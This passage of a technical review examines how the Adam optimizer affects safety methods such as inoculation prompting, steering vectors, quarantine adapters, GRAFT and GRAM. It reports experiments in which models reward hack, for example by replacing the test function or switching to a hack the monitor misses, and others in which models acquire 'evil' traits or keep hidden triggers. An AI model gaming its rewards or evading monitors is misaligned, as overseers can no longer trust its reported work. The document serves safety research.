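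The theory that Wichers and colleagues sketch in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fits the second reading. In their model, training pushes each trait toward a level that does not depend on the prompt. If a prompt already brings the trait to that level, training has little to add. Tan and colleagues' training curves also fit this reading. When they inoculated against Spanish in a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of Spanish answers without the prompt levelled off early, while capitalized English answers became almost certain. If inoculation had only slowed learning, the probability of Spanish answers should have kept rising slowly, although a falling learning rate can also flatten a curve.

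### What *Shifting the Gradient* found

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed comparison of preventative steering and inoculation prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 "evil" responses, using one of the two methods or neither. They trained LoRA adapters for three epochs, using AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 20 questions for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

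Before training, they also computed the gradient with respect to the activations at layer 20, where they add the vector. They took the cosine between the negative gradient and the "evil" vector. A positive cosine means training would push the activations towards evil, and a negative one means it would push them away.

| Defence | Loss on evil data before training | Gradient along the evil vector | Evil score after training |
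|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.703 | +0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Three inoculation prompts | 3.358 | +0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Steering at strength 2 | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The prompts and the steering vector gave about equal protection, but the prompts reduced the gradient's push towards evil to nearly zero, while the vector reversed it. The vector also raised the loss, which contradicts the idea that preventative steering works by making the data less surprising. A random vector of the same length raised the loss nearly as much, but it did not turn the gradient away from evil and gave little protection.

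The reversal follows from the way the vector enters the model. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to steering strength is

$$\frac{dL}{da} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot s$$

summed over positions $t$ in the text. At the strength where the loss is lowest, the slope is zero, and so is the total gradient along $s$. Beyond that strength the vector supplies more evil than the data call for, and training pushes back. The minimum was at a strength of about 0.75. Yet at a strength of 1 the evil score after training was still 63.3, compared with 33.3 at a strength of 2 and 2.8 at 9. Protection kept improving long after the vector had stopped making the data easier to predict.

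Grant and colleagues also directly controlled the gradient along the evil vector at the output of every layer during one pass through the data. The table gives the evil scores.

| Gradient along the evil vector | No defence | Steering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced away from evil | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced towards evil | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

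Forcing the gradient towards evil made a model evil even when it trained on harmless data, with a score of 97.7, while forcing it along a random direction did not. This is good causal evidence that the sign matters, at least for a short time. Forcing the gradient towards evil also made models much less coherent, and forcing it in either direction for more than one pass ruined them.

Removing this component of the gradient made almost no difference to an undefended model, so shrinking it, even to zero, is evidently no defence by itself. The model can presumably learn the trait along other directions, and AdamW's rescaling may also restore some of the movement along this one, as it can after any projection. The last row shows that reversal explains only part of the protection from steering and that inoculation prompting does not depend on this component.

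The pattern also varied between traits and models. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering strongly reversed the gradient but left an evil score of 55.8, while a single inoculation prompt lowered the score to 0.9. On Qwen3-4B, steering almost eliminated learned pirate speech, with a score of 2.5 instead of 95.2. It failed completely against hallucination, where the gradient was already negative without any defence. Grant and colleagues treat the cosine as a pre-training check that takes little compute and has known exceptions.

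### Does the reversal survive Adam?

For a single parameter, reversing the gradient reverses the step under Adam as well as under SGD. *Shifting the Gradient* measured only a reversal of one component of the gradient on the activations, which need not reverse each parameter's gradient, or even Adam's step along the same direction. Suppose the trait direction is $(1, 1, 1)$ and the downhill direction is $(-3, 1, 1)$. SGD moves away from the trait, by $-3 + 1 + 1 = -1$ along its direction. Adam's first step is proportional to $(-1, 1, 1)$, which moves towards the trait by $+1$. The measured component was also very small. A gradient with a cosine of $-0.0214$ has less than 0.05% of its squared length along the evil vector, so the other 99.95% could easily affect the result after rescaling.

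In practice the reversal seems to have persisted under AdamW, which Grant and colleagues used throughout. After training, with the vector removed, the steered model's activations had moved 7.0 units away from evil compared with the original model. The undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 units towards evil, and those of the model trained with inoculation prompts had moved 2.2 units towards it. Steering could also undo a trait that a model already had. In a variant that trained only on the responses, further training with the vector lowered an already evil model's score from 91.6 to 44.2, while further training with the prompts lowered it only to 89.9. Weaker pressure towards evil could not have lowered the score as much as the vector did, so something must have pushed the model away from evil.

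Inoculation prompting is harder to reconcile with Adam. If the prompt shrank every gradient by the same factor, AdamW would cancel the reduction from the first step, because the prompt is present from the start and $v$ never contains any larger gradients. The prompts still worked under AdamW, so uniform shrinking can't be the full explanation. The prompts might let the model fit the data with a smaller change to its weights. Or they might shrink only the gradients for the trait, while the rest of the example keeps $v$ large. Tan and colleagues' Spanish answers in capitals could work that way, since the model still has to learn the capitals. The prompts might also reduce the average gradient but not the noise, which would make Adam's steps smaller too.

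The model may also learn to show the trait only when the prompt is present. Tan and colleagues found that a new instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models, so the models had learned some of the trait. Grant and colleagues argue that this cannot fully explain the protection, because prompts about other traits gave none. But in their experiments the protection from prompts also weakened with more training. The evil score was 1.2 after a one-pass run and 31.6 after a three-pass run, while undefended models reached 90 in a single pass. This looks more like a delay in learning the trait than a permanent limit on how much of it the model learns, which is hard to reconcile with the early plateau Tan and colleagues reported.

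Cosines cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they don't depend on the gradient's length. It would be better to measure each parameter's mean gradient and root mean square gradient over the first hundred batches, with and without the prompt. The mean divided by the root mean square predicts Adam's average step, as explained earlier, and can be measured without training.

Nobody appears to have run the direct test, which is to fine-tune with each defence under both SGD and AdamW. Grant and colleagues took a single SGD step on each of 100 evil examples, updating all the weights. At layer 20, the step with steering moved the activations less towards evil, or further away from it, than the undefended step on every example, and the step with prompting did so on 93% of them. But they tested the theory only under SGD and the behaviour only under AdamW. A single step also can't measure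 the effects of momentum or the second moment.

The closest related experiment changed the learning schedule instead. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that how a model reaches a given loss may matter less than feared. However, they used no preventative steering or inoculation prompts, and a schedule scales every parameter's step equally, unlike Adam's denominator.

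If preventative steering works through reversal, it should protect the model under both SGD and the adaptive optimizer once they reach the same training loss. If it works by making gradients uniformly smaller, the protection should be much stronger under SGD. The comparison should include steering strengths near the one that minimizes the loss, where the gradient along the vector is close to zero, and strengths well above it. It should also test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that an earlier study favoured preventative steering for preserving a model's abilities without checking refusals.

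## Confining unwanted behaviour to a removable adapter

A steering vector adds the same push at every position in a text. An adapter can respond differently to each input, so it can supply more complicated behaviour, including skills the model did not have before. The developer lets a quarantine adapter supply the unwanted behaviour during training and then deletes the adapter. The usual argument that the rest of the model does not learn the behaviour relies on small gradients. LoRA adapters show unusually clearly what Adam does with small gradients, because half of each adapter starts with a gradient of zero.

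### How the two LoRA matrices learn

With a scaling constant $s$, a LoRA adapter turns the frozen weight matrix $W_0$ into

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\,G A^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\,B^\top G$$

Training normally starts with small random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter has no effect at first. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) shows that $B$ receives a gradient on the first step, while the gradient for $A$ is exactly zero. After that, the gradient for $A$ is proportional to how far $B$ has moved from zero.

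The smallest possible adapter has one number in each matrix, $a$ and $b$. In this example, $s = 1$, $a$ starts at $0.01$, $b$ starts at $0$, and $G$ stays at $-0.01$. After ten steps, the two numbers have moved as follows.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Movement of $b$ | Movement of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-7}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| SGD | $1$ | $10^{-3}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
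| Adam | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because its learning rate makes $b$ move as fast as it does under Adam. Even at that rate, SGD changes $a$ by less than 0.5% of its starting value, while Adam changes it by 8%. Adam doesn't move $a$ on the first update, but it takes 74% of a full step on the second and a full step by the tenth.

Under SGD, $A$ moves slowly only at first. With the higher learning rate and a steady gradient, $b$ grows to about the size of $a$ within a hundred steps, and from then on both move at similar speeds. *LoRA-GA$^2$* (2026) proves more generally that, early in training under SGD with small steps, LoRA behaves to a first approximation as if $A$ were frozen. Theoretical work on Adam, including *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and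 Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026), usually replaces it with fixed-size steps based on the sign of each gradient. Under that simplification, $A$ moves at full speed as soon as its gradient is nonzero.

Suppose a safety method makes $G$ a hundred times smaller on all the data. Under SGD, $b$ moves a hundred times less. The gradient on $a$ contains both the smaller $G$ and the smaller $b$, so early in training $a$ moves ten thousand times less. Under Adam, $a$ and $b$ both move almost as far as before, apart from a short delay while the gradient on $a$ is still close to Adam's epsilon.

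### The quarantine argument

A language model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p - y$, where $p$ is the token's predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives a token in an unwanted answer a probability of 10%, the gradient on that token's logit is $-0.9$. A quarantine adapter that raises the probability to 99% changes the gradient to $-0.01$. Backpropagation uses the logit gradients to compute the gradients in earlier layers, so the adapter that the developer means to deploy also receives much smaller gradients from this example.

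The argument so far holds for any optimizer. The next step is to conclude that the deployed adapter therefore learns little, but that depends on what else is in the training data.

**All the data show the behaviour.** If the unwanted token always comes next, the gradient keeps the same sign on every batch, and Adam takes full-size steps whether the gradient is $-0.9$ or $-0.01$. The deployed adapter has less to learn, because raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 2.3 to the log-odds, compared with 9.1 for raising it from 10% to 99.9%. But if the two adapters' effects on the log-odds add up, the deployed model still gives the unwanted token a probability of 53% after the quarantine adapter is removed. SGD might never get that far, because each step would be tiny.

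Real text is less predictable, which helps the quarantine. Suppose the token comes next 90% of the time and the quarantine adapter raises its predicted probability from 10% to 85%. The mean gradient on the token's logit falls from $-0.8$ to $-0.05$, but the noise from not knowing which token will come next stays the same. With one example per step, Adam's average step on that logit would drop from 94% of full size to 16%. Averaging 32 independent examples removes most of the noise, so Adam's average step would drop only to 69%. SGD's average step would shrink by a factor of sixteen in both cases. A larger batch can therefore weaken a quarantine under Adam.

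The deployed adapter also trains on clean examples, whose full-size gradients keep Adam's second moment large. Suppose a batch of 32 has ten unwanted examples and all the gradients start at the same size. Reducing the unwanted examples' gradients a hundredfold cuts their share of the summed gradient from 31% to about 0.5%, and Adam preserves most of this protection. LoRA should also have few parameters that respond only to unwanted text, since every token passes through the same small set of internal channels. This follows from the gradient formulas, but nobody appears to have measured it.

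Clean data can also reverse the gradient on the deployed adapter. With the quarantine adapter attached, the model may predict bad behaviour where the data contain good behaviour, and training then pushes the deployed adapter to counteract the quarantine adapter. An overly strong steering vector can cause the same reversal, and Adam takes full-size steps in response to reversed gradients.

The two cases can also occur in the same example. If a harmful answer is written in French and the quarantine adapter has learned only to be harmful, the French still produces large gradients. Several of the experiments below have this structure.

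### Security vectors, the 2023 version

Zhou and colleagues used an ordinary LoRA adapter as their quarantine adapter and called it a security vector. They trained it on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. In a second stage of this training, they also let the weights of the model, Llama 2 7B Chat, change, so that the adapter would keep producing harmful answers as those weights changed. They then froze the adapter and left it attached while they fine-tuned the model's weights on other harmful data.

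After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 rated the model's answers to harmful requests with the adapter removed. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst possible score, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Fine-tuning data | Without security vector | With security vector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 60% | 0% |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
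| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples and a new task | 54% | 0% |

In the last row, the model also learned the new task, recalling facts about invented people, with 100% accuracy (97% without the adapter).

The paper explains why this works using the update rule of plain SGD, but its experiments trained the adapter with AdamW and the model with Adafactor. Like AdamW, Adafactor normalizes gradients using a running average of their squares. The first four rows contain no clean data, so Adafactor should have undone any uniform shrinking of the gradients. The protection held anyway, so the paper's explanation must be incomplete.

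Two results suggest that the weights moved more than the argument implies. The model trained on the obedient-agent examples introduced itself as the agent and then refused the request. It had learned the part of the data that the adapter did not account for. After training on 1,000 harmful examples, the model's score on a maths test fell from 22.2 to 20.5 with the adapter and to 19.6 without it. The difference is small, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up something unforeseen from the harmful data or had trained for too long.

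They varied the learning rate and the number of epochs but not the optimizer. Protection weakened only at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-3}$, five times the rate used to make the adapter, and an adapter made at the higher rate restored it. They guess that the old adapter no longer worked once the model's weights had changed so much. Under Adafactor, step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so this pattern is what one would expect if step size mattered more than gradient size. However, the test used only 20 harmful requests.

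### Inoculation adapters

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested the idea much more widely and with a harder goal. The model had to learn and generalize one trait from the data without learning another trait that appeared in the same examples. They trained an inoculation adapter on the undesired trait, froze it while a task adapter learned from the data, and deployed only the task adapter. The inoculation adapter's examples can come from an unrelated set of conversations.

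They ran this procedure in nine set-ups covering five model families.

| Model | Trait to learn | Trait to suppress |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
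| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without instruction training | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

The comparison methods were inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation (which projects the undesired concept out of the activations during training), and a penalty for drifting from the original model on neutral text. Averaged over the nine set-ups, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the undesired trait most strongly, but it retained less of the desired trait than prompting or steering did. Two variants with trainable gates, which turn the inoculation adapter up or down for each token, retained more of the desired trait but suppressed the undesired one less. No comparison method beat every version of the adapter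 on both measures. The confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Inoculation adapters had the clearest advantage over inoculation prompting where a prompt could not bring out the undesired trait. In the cipher set-up, the model trained on 50,000 answers in encoded French, none of which contained an ordinary French word. With an inoculation adapter already trained to use the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning to encode its answers. Inoculation prompting failed in this set-up because no instruction could make the original model use a cipher it hadn't learned.

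Inoculation adapters also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompting, after which a system prompt such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" could bring back the suppressed trait. The basic adapter created no such triggers in the three set-ups where researchers tested for them, but the gated variants created some. In two of those set-ups, an automated search for harmful prompts found none that made the models trained with the basic adapter significantly worse than the original model.

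The researchers used AdamW in every run, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ in eight set-ups and $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in the other. They cite a lower starting loss as evidence of reduced optimization pressure, but it appeared in most set-ups, not all. Because each task example shows both traits, the desired one should keep supplying large gradients, so AdamW could preserve much of the reduction in pressure. The results are therefore compatible with the reduced-pressure explanation, but also with several others.

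In one control, a frozen adapter of random numbers, scaled to the same size as the inoculation adapter, gave about the same results as ordinary fine-tuning, so merely disturbing the model does not help. In another, an adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both traits somewhat in several set-ups. Riché and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned both traits in a form that depends on the attached adapter. They also propose that, with the real inoculation adapter, whatever the task adapter still learns about the undesired trait builds on the frozen adapter and stops working without it.

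This second mechanism doesn't require small gradients, and it could work equally well under Adam and SGD. One way to look for it is to reattach the inoculation adapter after training. If the undesired trait is stronger with both adapters than with the inoculation adapter alone, the task adapter has learned some of the trait in a form that depends on the inoculation adapter. The same mechanism could explain the loss of the desired trait.

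Developers can still directly control how fast the gates learn under Adam, because Adam doesn't cancel a learning rate. Riché and colleagues trained the gates at 30 times the task adapter's learning rate and found this important, since the gates had to adjust before the task adapter learned the trait. In the second gated variant, the program also multiplies the task adapter's output by $1-g$, where $g$ is the gate's value. All gates start at 0.5, which halves the task adapter's gradients, but AdamW cancels this reduction. AdamW can preserve a gate's effect only to the extent that $g$ differs between tokens.

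### Training both adapters at once

An inoculation adapter cannot change while the task adapter trains. GRAFT, a method from Ward and colleagues, instead trains a task adapter and a forget adapter together, and uses gradient routing to control which examples update each one. A monitor looks for reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Flagged examples update only the forget adapter, with doubled gradients, while all others update both adapters. The developer removes the forget adapter after training.

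GRAFT is the only method here whose designers changed Adam because of the cancellation. They used a raw denominator. In up to 38% of its attempts in their largest reinforcement-learning experiment, the full model used the hack that the monitor could detect. As a rough calculation at that rate, if flagged and unflagged attempts gave gradients of the same size and direction, the retain adapter would receive 0.62 times its normal gradient and the forget adapter $0.62 + 2 \times 0.38 = 1.38$ times. The forget adapter would then move 2.2 times as far as the retain adapter with a raw denominator, but the same distance with a shared one.

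In that experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected one of them. When that cheat was penalized, the model learned to use another on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell close to zero after the forget adapter was removed. With the same two adapters but no routing, the cheating rate was still 22%, so adding and deleting spare capacity was not enough.

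A second experiment compared GRAFT with an inoculation adapter. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents. Half of the records contained reward hacking, and a fifth of the hacks were labelled. They then explicitly told the model to hack. The model trained with GRAFT hacked on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data and 80% for one trained with GRAFT without routing. GRAFT also did better than the inoculation adapter, and they conclude that a fixed adapter's ability to explain the hacks cannot be the whole reason for GRAFT's success. They ran each method only once. Their main comparisons vary the training method and not the optimizer, so they don't show how much GRAFT gains from the raw denominator.

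### Adapters initialized from a steering direction

Routing needs labels, but Ward and colleagues also mention a concurrent blog post describing an experiment that tried to avoid them. The July 2026 experiment started two LoRA adapters in different positions and relied on absorption for the sorting. It used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its solution.

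The experimenter first computed a "hacking" direction, the mean difference in activations between synthetic hacked and honest solutions, and used it to decide which gradients to route. Routing with this direction cut hacking to zero, but so did routing with a direction made from texts about vampires and werewolves, and a random direction cut it from 0.323 to 0.094. These results were confounded because, to save time, the experimenter had inserted four ready-made hacks into each batch for the first 30 steps without matching honest solutions. Routing therefore only had to separate inserted text from the model's own, which almost any meaningful direction could do. With the confound removed, no label-free direction scored above 0.5 as a detector of hacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

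The next attempt dropped the routing. The two adapters started from opposite signs of the hacking direction, so that hacks would be easier to learn in the quarantine adapter. After 30 steps, the full model's hack rate was 0.529. Resetting the quarantine adapter to its starting values cut that rate by 63%, to 0.195, and left the model with an honest solve rate of 0.172.

When the signs were reversed, so that the deployed adapter had the head start on hacking, the deployed model did barely worse, with a hack rate of 0.22 and a solve rate of 0.15. The evaluations used 32 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 at these rates, so the experiment can't show that the sign mattered. Splitting the adapter and deleting half of what it had learned may account for most of the drop. The write-up gives a learning rate but doesn't name the optimizer, and no runs compared optimizers.

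The choice of optimizer should matter a good deal for this approach, because starting one adapter with larger values gives it less of an advantage under Adam. Suppose two small adapters act on the same weight, with $a_1 = 0.1$ in the quarantine adapter, $a_2 = 0.01$ in the deployed one, and both $b$s starting at zero. Each adapter contributes $b$ times $a$ to the weight. SGD moves each $b$ in proportion to its $a$, so the contributions are in the ratio $a_1^2 : a_2^2$, or 100 to 1. Adam moves both $b$s equally, so the ratio starts at only 10 to 1. Adam also moves both $a$s equally, and at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ with a steady gradient, the ratio falls below 5 to 1 within a hundred steps, while under SGD it stays at 100 to 1.

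*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) generalizes this difference. When $B$ starts at zero, training under SGD depends on the initial $A$ only through $A^\top A$, which contains the squares. Under Adam, training depends on the individual entries of $A$, up to reordering its rows and changing their signs. Two initializations that are equivalent under SGD can therefore train differently under Adam.

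### GRAM: separate modules for dual-use knowledge

The methods above change a finished model, whereas Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, build the removable parts in from the start. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each dual-use subject, meaning a subject where knowledge can help both legitimate users and attackers. A developer could then serve the full model to a vetted virology laboratory and the same model without its virology modules to everyone else.

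Text on a dual-use subject runs through the core network and that subject's modules. It always updates the modules but updates the core only with a set probability (0.5 in the main experiments). General text updates the core, occasionally with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the core works with or without it.

The comparison method also uses removable parts. It first trains a model on general text alone, then freezes that model and trains one LoRA adapter per subject. If the labels are right, the frozen model has never been trained on dual-use text, so removing a subject doesn't depend on small gradients or absorption.

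Roland and colleagues measure performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to match the tested model's loss. The table shows results for models with 26 million parameters trained on children's stories, with four story topics as stand-ins for dual-use subjects.

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
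| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched filtering, which needs a separately trained model for every combination of topics. The LoRA models removed more but were worse at general text.

With realistic data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language, GRAM and LoRA both came close to filtering at 800 million parameters. But GRAM's modules worked equally well one at a time or all together, whereas adding several LoRA adapters at once made the model worse on every subject. When half of all the text lost its labels, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering. LoRA and filtering had to treat unlabelled text as general, so unlabelled dual-use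 text trained the core. GRAM ran unlabelled text through every module. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lower ratio to absorption, though they did not test that directly.

The architecture of the removable part seems to matter less than how it is trained. In models with 100 million parameters, GRAM was also built with LoRA adapters, and the two-stage method was also run with GRAM's modules. Changing only the architecture had little effect on the results, while changing the training procedure had more.

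From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods stayed close to filtering, and the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues caution in a companion post that this measure is relative. The larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Models above 800 million parameters had only one run each.

The researchers trained every model with AdamW, using decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 and weight decay of 0.1. They tuned learning rates and batch sizes but not the decay rates, and they did not try another optimizer. Each set of GRAM parameters has its own AdamW optimizer, which runs only when those parameters have received a gradient, so momentum and weight decay do not change a module while it is skipped.

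One result suggests that the optimizer may matter. Large batches don't fit in memory, so training adds up gradients from several small batches before each optimizer step. In most of the smaller GRAM runs, all the small batches in a step held the same kind of data. In the 5-billion-parameter runs, each step mixed several kinds, and GRAM's performance on kept subjects jumped. A test at 200 million parameters reproduced the jump, though with one run per configuration.

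| Method | Small batches in each step | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | One kind | 0.95 | 0.76 | – |
| | Mixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| GRAM | One kind | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| | Mixed | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| LoRA adapters | One kind | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| | Mixed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Roland and colleagues suspect that, when each step used only one kind of data, gradients from general text diluted those meant for GRAM's modules. This can't explain the whole effect, because the ordinary model has no modules and its score on kept subjects still fell by 0.24, compared with 0.36 for GRAM.

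Adam could be part of the reason. Under SGD, a rare subject has the same total effect whether its gradients arrive all at once or spread over a hundred steps. Under Adam, a large isolated gradient also increases the denominator that scales down its update. Adam's equations imply that, with these decay rates, a gradient ten times the usual size for a parameter has only about half the total effect it would have had if spread out. This explanation is conjecture, but it could be checked with little compute by repeating the 200-million-parameter test using SGD with momentum.

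## Running controls that separate the optimizer from the method

Most experiments described so far varied the safety method and kept the optimizer fixed. They can show that a method works with Adam, but not whether Adam strengthened or weakened it. A reported effect is an optimizer artifact if its sign or rough size changes when researchers switch only the optimizer and match the training loss.

The table lists eight controls, roughly from least to most resource-intensive. Every control except logging needs a treated run, which uses the safety method, and an untreated run with the same optimizer settings.

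| Control | What it isolates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log how far each group of parameters moves | Whether the method changed the steps at all | Does not identify the cause |
| Set weight decay to zero | Shrinking of weights | Weights may grow in a long run |
| Set $\beta_1$ to zero | Momentum | Makes steps much noisier |
| Sweep epsilon | Adam's enlargement of small gradients | Large values need a new learning rate |
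| Use a raw denominator | The modified gradient's effect on $v$ | Needs a custom optimizer |
| Apply the mask or scale after the step | Everything the optimizer does to the modification | Lets the unmodified gradient into $m$ and $v$ |
| Plain SGD | Momentum and $v$ together | May train badly |
| SGD with momentum | $v$, with momentum kept | May train badly, and has more settings to tune |

### One gradient, four runs

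Suppose a parameter has a steady gradient of 0.02, and a safety method multiplies that gradient by 0.1 on all data from the start of training. With a learning rate of 0.005 for SGD and $10^{-4}$ for Adam, the step without the method is $10^{-4}$ under both. The steps with the method, ignoring epsilon and weight decay, are as follows.

| Run | First moment | Square root of second moment | Treated step | Share of untreated step |
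|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | – | – | $10^{-5}$ | 10% |
| Adam, shared denominator | 0.002 | 0.002 | $10^{-4}$ | 100% |
| Adam, raw denominator | 0.002 | 0.02 | $10^{-5}$ | 10% |
| Adam, scaling after the step | 0.02 | 0.02 | $10^{-5}$ | 10% |

The second and third runs differ only in which gradient enters $v$, so the shared denominator must be cancelling the method. An SGD run alone could not show this, because it also removes momentum and changes the learning rate.

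The last two runs agree only because the factor of 0.1 never changes. If the method scales a random half of the batches, a developer who applies the scale after the step will get a different result. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, 90% of a gradient's effect comes through momentum on later steps, half of which are at full size. If $v$ is steady, the share of a scaled batch's gradient that gets through is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1) \approx 0.51$$

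instead of the intended 0.1. For methods that treat batches differently, the raw denominator is therefore the better control. For projection, it is better to modify the finished step, since a raw denominator can still leak.

### Reading the pattern of results

In the next table, "yes" means that the treated run was safer than the untreated run with the same optimizer.

| SGD | Adam, shared | Adam, raw | Adam, after step | Likely reading |
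|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The method does not depend on these details of the optimizer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The shared denominator cancels the method |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Adam turns the step, as it can after a projection |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Blocked gradients return through momentum |
| Yes | No | No | No | Something else about SGD matters, such as poor training or a different solution |
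| No | Yes | No | No | The method needs the shared denominator, perhaps to enlarge a small corrective gradient |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | SGD trained too badly to show the effect, or the method needs Adam's normalization |
| No | No | No | No | The method fails, or gradient clipping cancels it before the optimizer runs |

Real results will likely show partial effects. It helps to fill in the table once for parameter movement and once for behaviour. If the method reduces movement but the behaviour stays the same, the optimizer worked as the designer intended and the method probably targeted the wrong parameters.

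Untreated runs with each optimizer are essential because the optimizer alone can change how often a model gives harmful answers. Suppose the rate is 40% after ordinary training with Adam and 38% with a safety method, while the figures for SGD are 15% and 5%. The method lowers the rate by 2 points under Adam and 10 under SGD. Someone who compared only the treated runs could attribute their whole 33-point gap to the method working better with SGD, although 25 points of it are there without the method.

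A test of the raw denominator also needs a control run with the shared denominator and a lower learning rate, because smaller steps alone might explain the benefit. Replacing the shared denominator doesn't always help. When Hu and colleagues computed the denominator only from replayed old data, forgetting was worse than with the shared one.

### What the cheaper controls can miss

For logging, the most useful quantity is each group's change relative to its size:

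$$r_t = \frac{\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t\|}{\|\theta_t\|}$$

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) used this ratio for a whole model, but a safety developer should compute it separately for protected and unprotected parameters. For a LoRA adapter, logging the absolute change in $BA$ is better because $B$ starts at zero.

The training program can also keep a second copy of $v$, computed from the unmodified gradient, without using it for updates. At any step, it can then calculate the update that this raw denominator would have produced with the same $m$. This requires storing one extra number per parameter but no extra run. Mrabah and colleagues made a similar swap in their diagnostics, replacing only the denominator and comparing the resulting steps. Because the calculation covers a single step, it can't show where a full run would have ended. Mrabah and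 colleagues also found that repairing the denominator was only partly effective once Adam had moved the model far from its starting point, so a proper test should use the raw denominator from the beginning.

Setting weight decay to zero is the cleanest change. AdamW applies decay outside the adaptive denominator, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so removing it leaves the rest of the current step unchanged. If a masked weight still moves without decay, the next control is to set $\beta_1$ to zero as well. Any remaining movement suggests a bug.

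Without $\beta_1$, Adam becomes RMSProp, which trains noticeably worse. In Orvieto and Gower's language-model experiments, its perplexity was 5.2 points higher than Adam's after separate tuning. Removing momentum can also change the denominator. Kyo (2026), in *A Self-Generated Floor on Adam's ε*, used Adam to reconstruct a matrix from measurements that contained little information about some rows. Oscillations in the well-measured rows disturbed the gradients of the others and kept their $v$ from shrinking. For the least-measured row, $\sqrt{v}$ settled at a level 8.5 times as high with $\beta_1 = 0$ as with $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

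Kyo's main result is that lowering epsilon let Adam solve harder versions of the problem, as theory predicted, but only up to a point. The gain matched the prediction well from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$, was only about half the predicted size from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-8}$, and almost disappeared between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-12}$. The oscillations kept $\sqrt{v}$ above the smaller epsilons, at a level that rose with the learning rate. The study included no neural networks, so $10^{-8}$ is not a general threshold, but the result does show why sweeping epsilon downward is a weak control. If nothing changes, epsilon was already too small to matter, and the rest of the denominator may still be cancelling the safety method.

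An upward sweep is more useful because it turns Adam gradually into SGD with momentum. For a steady gradient $g$ that a method scales by $c$, the treated step as a share of the untreated step is

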